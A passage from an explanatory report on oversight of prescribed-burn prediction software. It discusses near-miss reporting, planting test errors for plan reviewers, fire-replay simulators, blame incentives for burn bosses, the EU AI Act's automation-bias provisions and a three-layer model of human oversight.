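independent ones. That is still a lot.

Measurement errors are a bigger worry. In at least two of the escapes that GAO describes, staff seem to have recorded the wrong fuel moisture, and the humidity log at Las Dispensas was doubtful too. If a wrong prediction matches a wrong reading, the program passes the check. People who know the prediction may also see what they expect, so the observer should write down a flame length before looking at the program's figure. A photograph of the flames beside a marked pole would be better than an estimate by eye.

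These scores miss some errors. The crew size at Las Dispensas came from a mistake about how fast people must build fireline, which perfect flame-length predictions would not have corrected. An agency could check that calculation by timing crews in training and comparing their speed with how fast the edge of a simulated fire grows.

### Accurate on ordinary days

A program can score well on 100 burns and still fail badly on the few that matter most. Suppose its predictions are unbiased on 95 mild days, but flames are twice as long as predicted on five days near the limits of the prescription. The average error over all 100 days is 5 percent, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so it is not clearly different from zero.

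If the agency scores the five days separately, the average error is 100 percent with a standard error of about 16, and the fault is obvious. So the agency has to decide in advance to report the hottest, driest and windiest burns separately. The 2022 reviewers' finding about the upper end of prescriptions is a good reason to start with those burns.

There are no burns to score outside the prescription. Staff can still test part of the advice, because they can measure humidity and fuel moisture without lighting a fire. They could take both readings on days when they cancelled a burn, which would fill some of the gap that cancelled burns leave in the record. For flame length and spread on really bad days, they would have to use wildfires, where firefighting changes the result and few people have time to take notes. A good proxy score should therefore lead an overseer to trust the program more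 on the kinds of day the score covers, but hardly any more in a windstorm.

### Reporting the fires that nearly escaped

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same ridge on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way of warning TWA's.

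The US aviation regulator responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report their own mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. People have filed more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a confusing chart before it causes a fatal accident.

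Fire management has a partial equivalent in the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center, which accepts lessons from the field and keeps a database of incident reviews. *Annual Incident Review Summaries* describes how the Center also condenses each year's reviews into a document of about ten pages with exercises for crews. These products are for training. A burn boss can learn from them how a fire crossed a line in Idaho, but to calculate how often such incidents happen, an agency also needs the number of burns without one.

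Tracking the rate of near misses could help an agency detect a rise in risk sooner. Suppose that for every fire that escapes, crews catch 20 that cross the line. That ratio is a guess, but it would put the near-miss rate at 3.2 percent. An agency could then detect a doubling in near misses with about 700 burns for each planning tool, compared with 14,700 to detect a doubling in escapes. This works only if whatever doubles the near misses also raises the risk of escape, and only if people report consistently. A new manager who encourages reporting could double the count without any change in the fires.

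The U.S. Forest Service review encouraged staff to report "weak signals", meaning small problems that people get used to when nothing bad follows. It also suggested a learning review whenever a burn escapes but nobody declares a wildfire, which would capture many of the cases missing from the official count. But the review also described a culture that instils fear of failure, and found that managers often declared wildfires too late, apparently because they expected to suffer for declaring them. People who hesitate to declare an actual escape are unlikely to volunteer a report of a near escape unless they get protection similar to the pilots'. Even then, the near-miss experiments described earlier suggest that many readers won't treat the reports as warnings.

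### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, so their supervisors test them with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Whether the screener flags the weapon or misses it, a message then reveals that it was a test. The tests give screeners practice and let supervisors estimate how many weapons each screener would catch.

The practice probably helps. In a 2007 follow-up to their research on rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that many remedies failed, but one worked. They gave volunteers short bursts of searches with common targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. The bursts seem to work by making people more willing to report a target, so false alarms should rise as well.

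Undercover tests of whole checkpoints have exposed larger problems. In 2015 news organisations revealed that US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests show that a safeguard can perform very badly while nearly every flight lands safely. They included body searches as well as X-ray screening, so the failure rate isn't a measure of X-ray screening alone.

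Planting errors in burn plans is only a proposal, but the method would suit technical review. At present, an agency knows only that most burns go well, not what share of faults its reviewers catch. A coordinator could occasionally send each reviewer a copy of a plan with one deliberate fault. The fuel description might leave out grass shown on the vegetation map, or the complexity analysis might cite computer runs that aren't in the appendix. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 such faults, the agency would know that they catch about 60 percent, give or take 14 points.

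The doctored plan must never reach a crew, so the coordinator would have to keep it outside the approval system, withdraw it as soon as the reviewer had answered, and review the real plan separately. Reviewers might resent being tricked, or they might look for the kinds of fault that coordinators tend to plant and read the rest less carefully. Coordinators can also plant only mistakes that someone has already thought of. Confusing a fire's speed with a crew's speed would make an excellent test now, but it might not have occurred to anyone in 2019.

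### Replaying old fires

The Orange County Fire Authority in California hopes to let commanders rehearse for wildfires without waiting for real ones, much as pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Firehouse's *Orange County, CA, Fire Authority to Test Software to Improve Wildfire Response* (2026) describes how commanders would go back to historical fires, try different responses and see how each might have changed the fire.

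Paladin Industries makes the software. *OCFA to test Paladin Industries software in Orange County* (Turner, 2026) reports that testing should begin this winter, so there are no results yet. Division chief Mike Sheehan said existing models show where a fire could be in one, three or ten hours if nobody fights it. The new software is meant to compare actions, such as building a containment line or dropping retardant.

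Paladin's founder, Jackson Yip, said the company avoids AI so that it can "dig into the reasons" why a simulated fire spread as it did. That should make errors easier to trace, but it doesn't make the simulator accurate.

By replaying past fires in a simulator, a commander can face ten disastrous fires in a week and see a result each time, which a career in fire doesn't offer. But the real outcome is known only for the choices that were actually made. For any other choice, the simulator generates both the outcome the commander learns from and the score. If it exaggerates how well retardant holds in high wind, commanders will practise relying on retardant in those conditions and get higher scores for doing so.

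The fire authority could limit this danger by first simulating each fire with the actions that crews took and comparing the result with the real perimeter hour by hour. The comparison should use fires that the developers did not use to tune the software. Trainers should also disguise well-known fires, since a commander who recognises a fire knows how it ended, and include some fires that never became serious. They could also put a wrong wind forecast in a replay to see who notices, which would be unsafe on a real burn.

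### Who gets the blame

People have to be willing to act on what these checks reveal. The administrator can refuse to authorise a prescribed burn, the burn boss can call it off, and firefighters can turn down an assignment they consider unsafe. But at Las Dispensas, some people thought the conditions were risky and took part anyway.

The 2022 reviewers called the burn boss the Forest Service's "single point of success or failure". The agency counts acres treated and tracks reductions in risk, but it doesn't generally hold field staff accountable for reducing risk. Pay favours fighting wildfires over preventing them, since firefighters get no hazard pay on prescribed burns and some employees don't get overtime, according to The Durango Herald.

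Blame also depends on what the program recommended. In the earlier illustration, an escape did 500 times as much harm as a burn did good, so burning made sense if the chance of escape was below 0.2 percent. Suppose that, before the program gives its recommendation, a burn boss personally stands to lose 500 times as much from an escape as they would gain from a burn. Both ratios are invented.

| Program's recommendation | Personal cost of an escape, as a multiple of the credit for burning | Burn boss burns if the chance of escape seems below |
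|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.2% |
| Burn | 250, because others share the blame | 0.4% |
| Wait | 2,000, because the burn boss overrode the program | 0.05% |

A burn boss who puts the chance at 0.3 percent should wait, but will burn if the program recommends it. One who puts it at 0.1 percent should burn, but will wait if the program recommends waiting. Both follow advice they believe is wrong, for sensible personal reasons.

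The law can further influence the choice. The US government is immune from negligence claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, but it loses that immunity if an employee broke a specific mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* in 1988. A firm requirement such as the 30-minute limit protects the public, but it also gives claimants a rule to cite, so an agency's lawyers might prefer softer wording. In Florida, a certified burn manager who meets the state's requirements, including a written prescription, is liable only for gross negligence. This encourages careful paperwork and keeps burners in business, but it gives a burn boss less reason to question a plan that is complete but wrong.

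Federal employees rarely face civil claims personally, because the government takes their place as defendant, but this does not protect them from criminal charges. In October 2022 an Oregon sheriff arrested a Forest Service burn boss after a prescribed burn spread onto a private ranch. One arrest can affect how burn bosses everywhere see the risk, much as one escaped burn does.

An agency can't remove all blame, and probably shouldn't, but it could assign blame more evenly. Reviewers could pick some burns at random, including uneventful ones, and ask what evidence the burn boss had for following or overriding the program's advice. A burn boss who overrode it because of a new wind reading would do well, while one who followed it without looking at the fuel would do badly, even if the fire went out on time.

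### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union has tried to put this kind of vigilance into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The companies must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

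Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice, which was the more common mistake among the clinicians described earlier. They also see a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, under its deadlines and staffing. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people, but the Act doesn't give it the same duty about bias.

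Enforcement would be hard too. A regulator can't prove that an overseer relied too much on a system without knowing what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish this for many decisions. A decision not to light a burn is a clear example. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and users accountable.

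A deeper criticism is that people may be unable to do what the law expects. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies of this kind rely on abilities that people mostly lack. The experiments with fictitious tissue samples support his argument, because participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but kept copying its errors. A provider could satisfy Article 14's wording on awareness with a warning that changes nobody's decisions. The Act's requirements that people be able to interpret and override the AI's output could do more good, if people have the time and evidence to do so.

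These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed the date for its listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only delayed the high-risk rules and left them as demanding as before.

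Most fire tools would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch firefighters and other emergency responders, or set priorities for dispatching them, so a European fire service that used a learned model to send crews to new fires would have to comply. A program that picks a day for a prescribed burn doesn't fit well under any heading on the list. The Act doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so the Rothermel equation, and perhaps Paladin's simulator, would be exempt. People can still rely too heavily on an equation, as they did on the number 18. EU law also doesn't apply to American agencies burning American forests.

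### Three layers of oversight

If one person's vigilance isn't enough, an organisation can divide the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They separate it into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or how people use it. Compliance overseers enforce the rules.

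For monitoring to work, the right information has to be available, and people have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a remedy that is practical at that moment. At Las Dispensas, information about the southwest wind was available and easy to notice, and the burn boss had the authority to stop, so the weak points were more likely interpretation and willingness.

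Their air traffic control example combines these layers. AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. Controllers can ignore or override a recommendation at once, and they and their supervisors can switch off a faulty system. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI, engineers trace the causes of errors, and developers study which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected. Permanent logs record the intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path, so staff can replay an incident and find which step failed.

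Gaube and colleagues wrote this example and three others to try out a template for documenting oversight. They found that filling it in exposed gaps, such as two overseers in a hiring case who might each leave a problem to the other. They didn't test whether organisations that use it suffer less harm. Under their definition, the quality of oversight depends on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which nobody could measure from a few years of burns.

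Air traffic controllers learn within minutes, from radar, whether an aircraft followed its predicted path. Fire managers may have to wait much longer to learn whether a fire is out, because a pile of logs can smoulder all winter. But while controllers can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to check a calculation, fire managers can postpone lighting a burn until the next day to do so.

Most of the seven conditions of 2022 strengthen the real-time and compliance layers. Administrators sign daily, more people attend the briefing, and someone certifies their attendance. The systemic layer is weak. It would need someone assigned to collect predictions and results from hundreds of burns, find the fuel model whose predictions are too low in windy grass, and have it corrected or withdrawn. The Forest Service plans to add contributing factors to its database of escapes, which will help people study the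 few burns that escape each year. Evidence of a biased model would appear soonest in the thousands of burns that don't escape, so the database would have to include those too.
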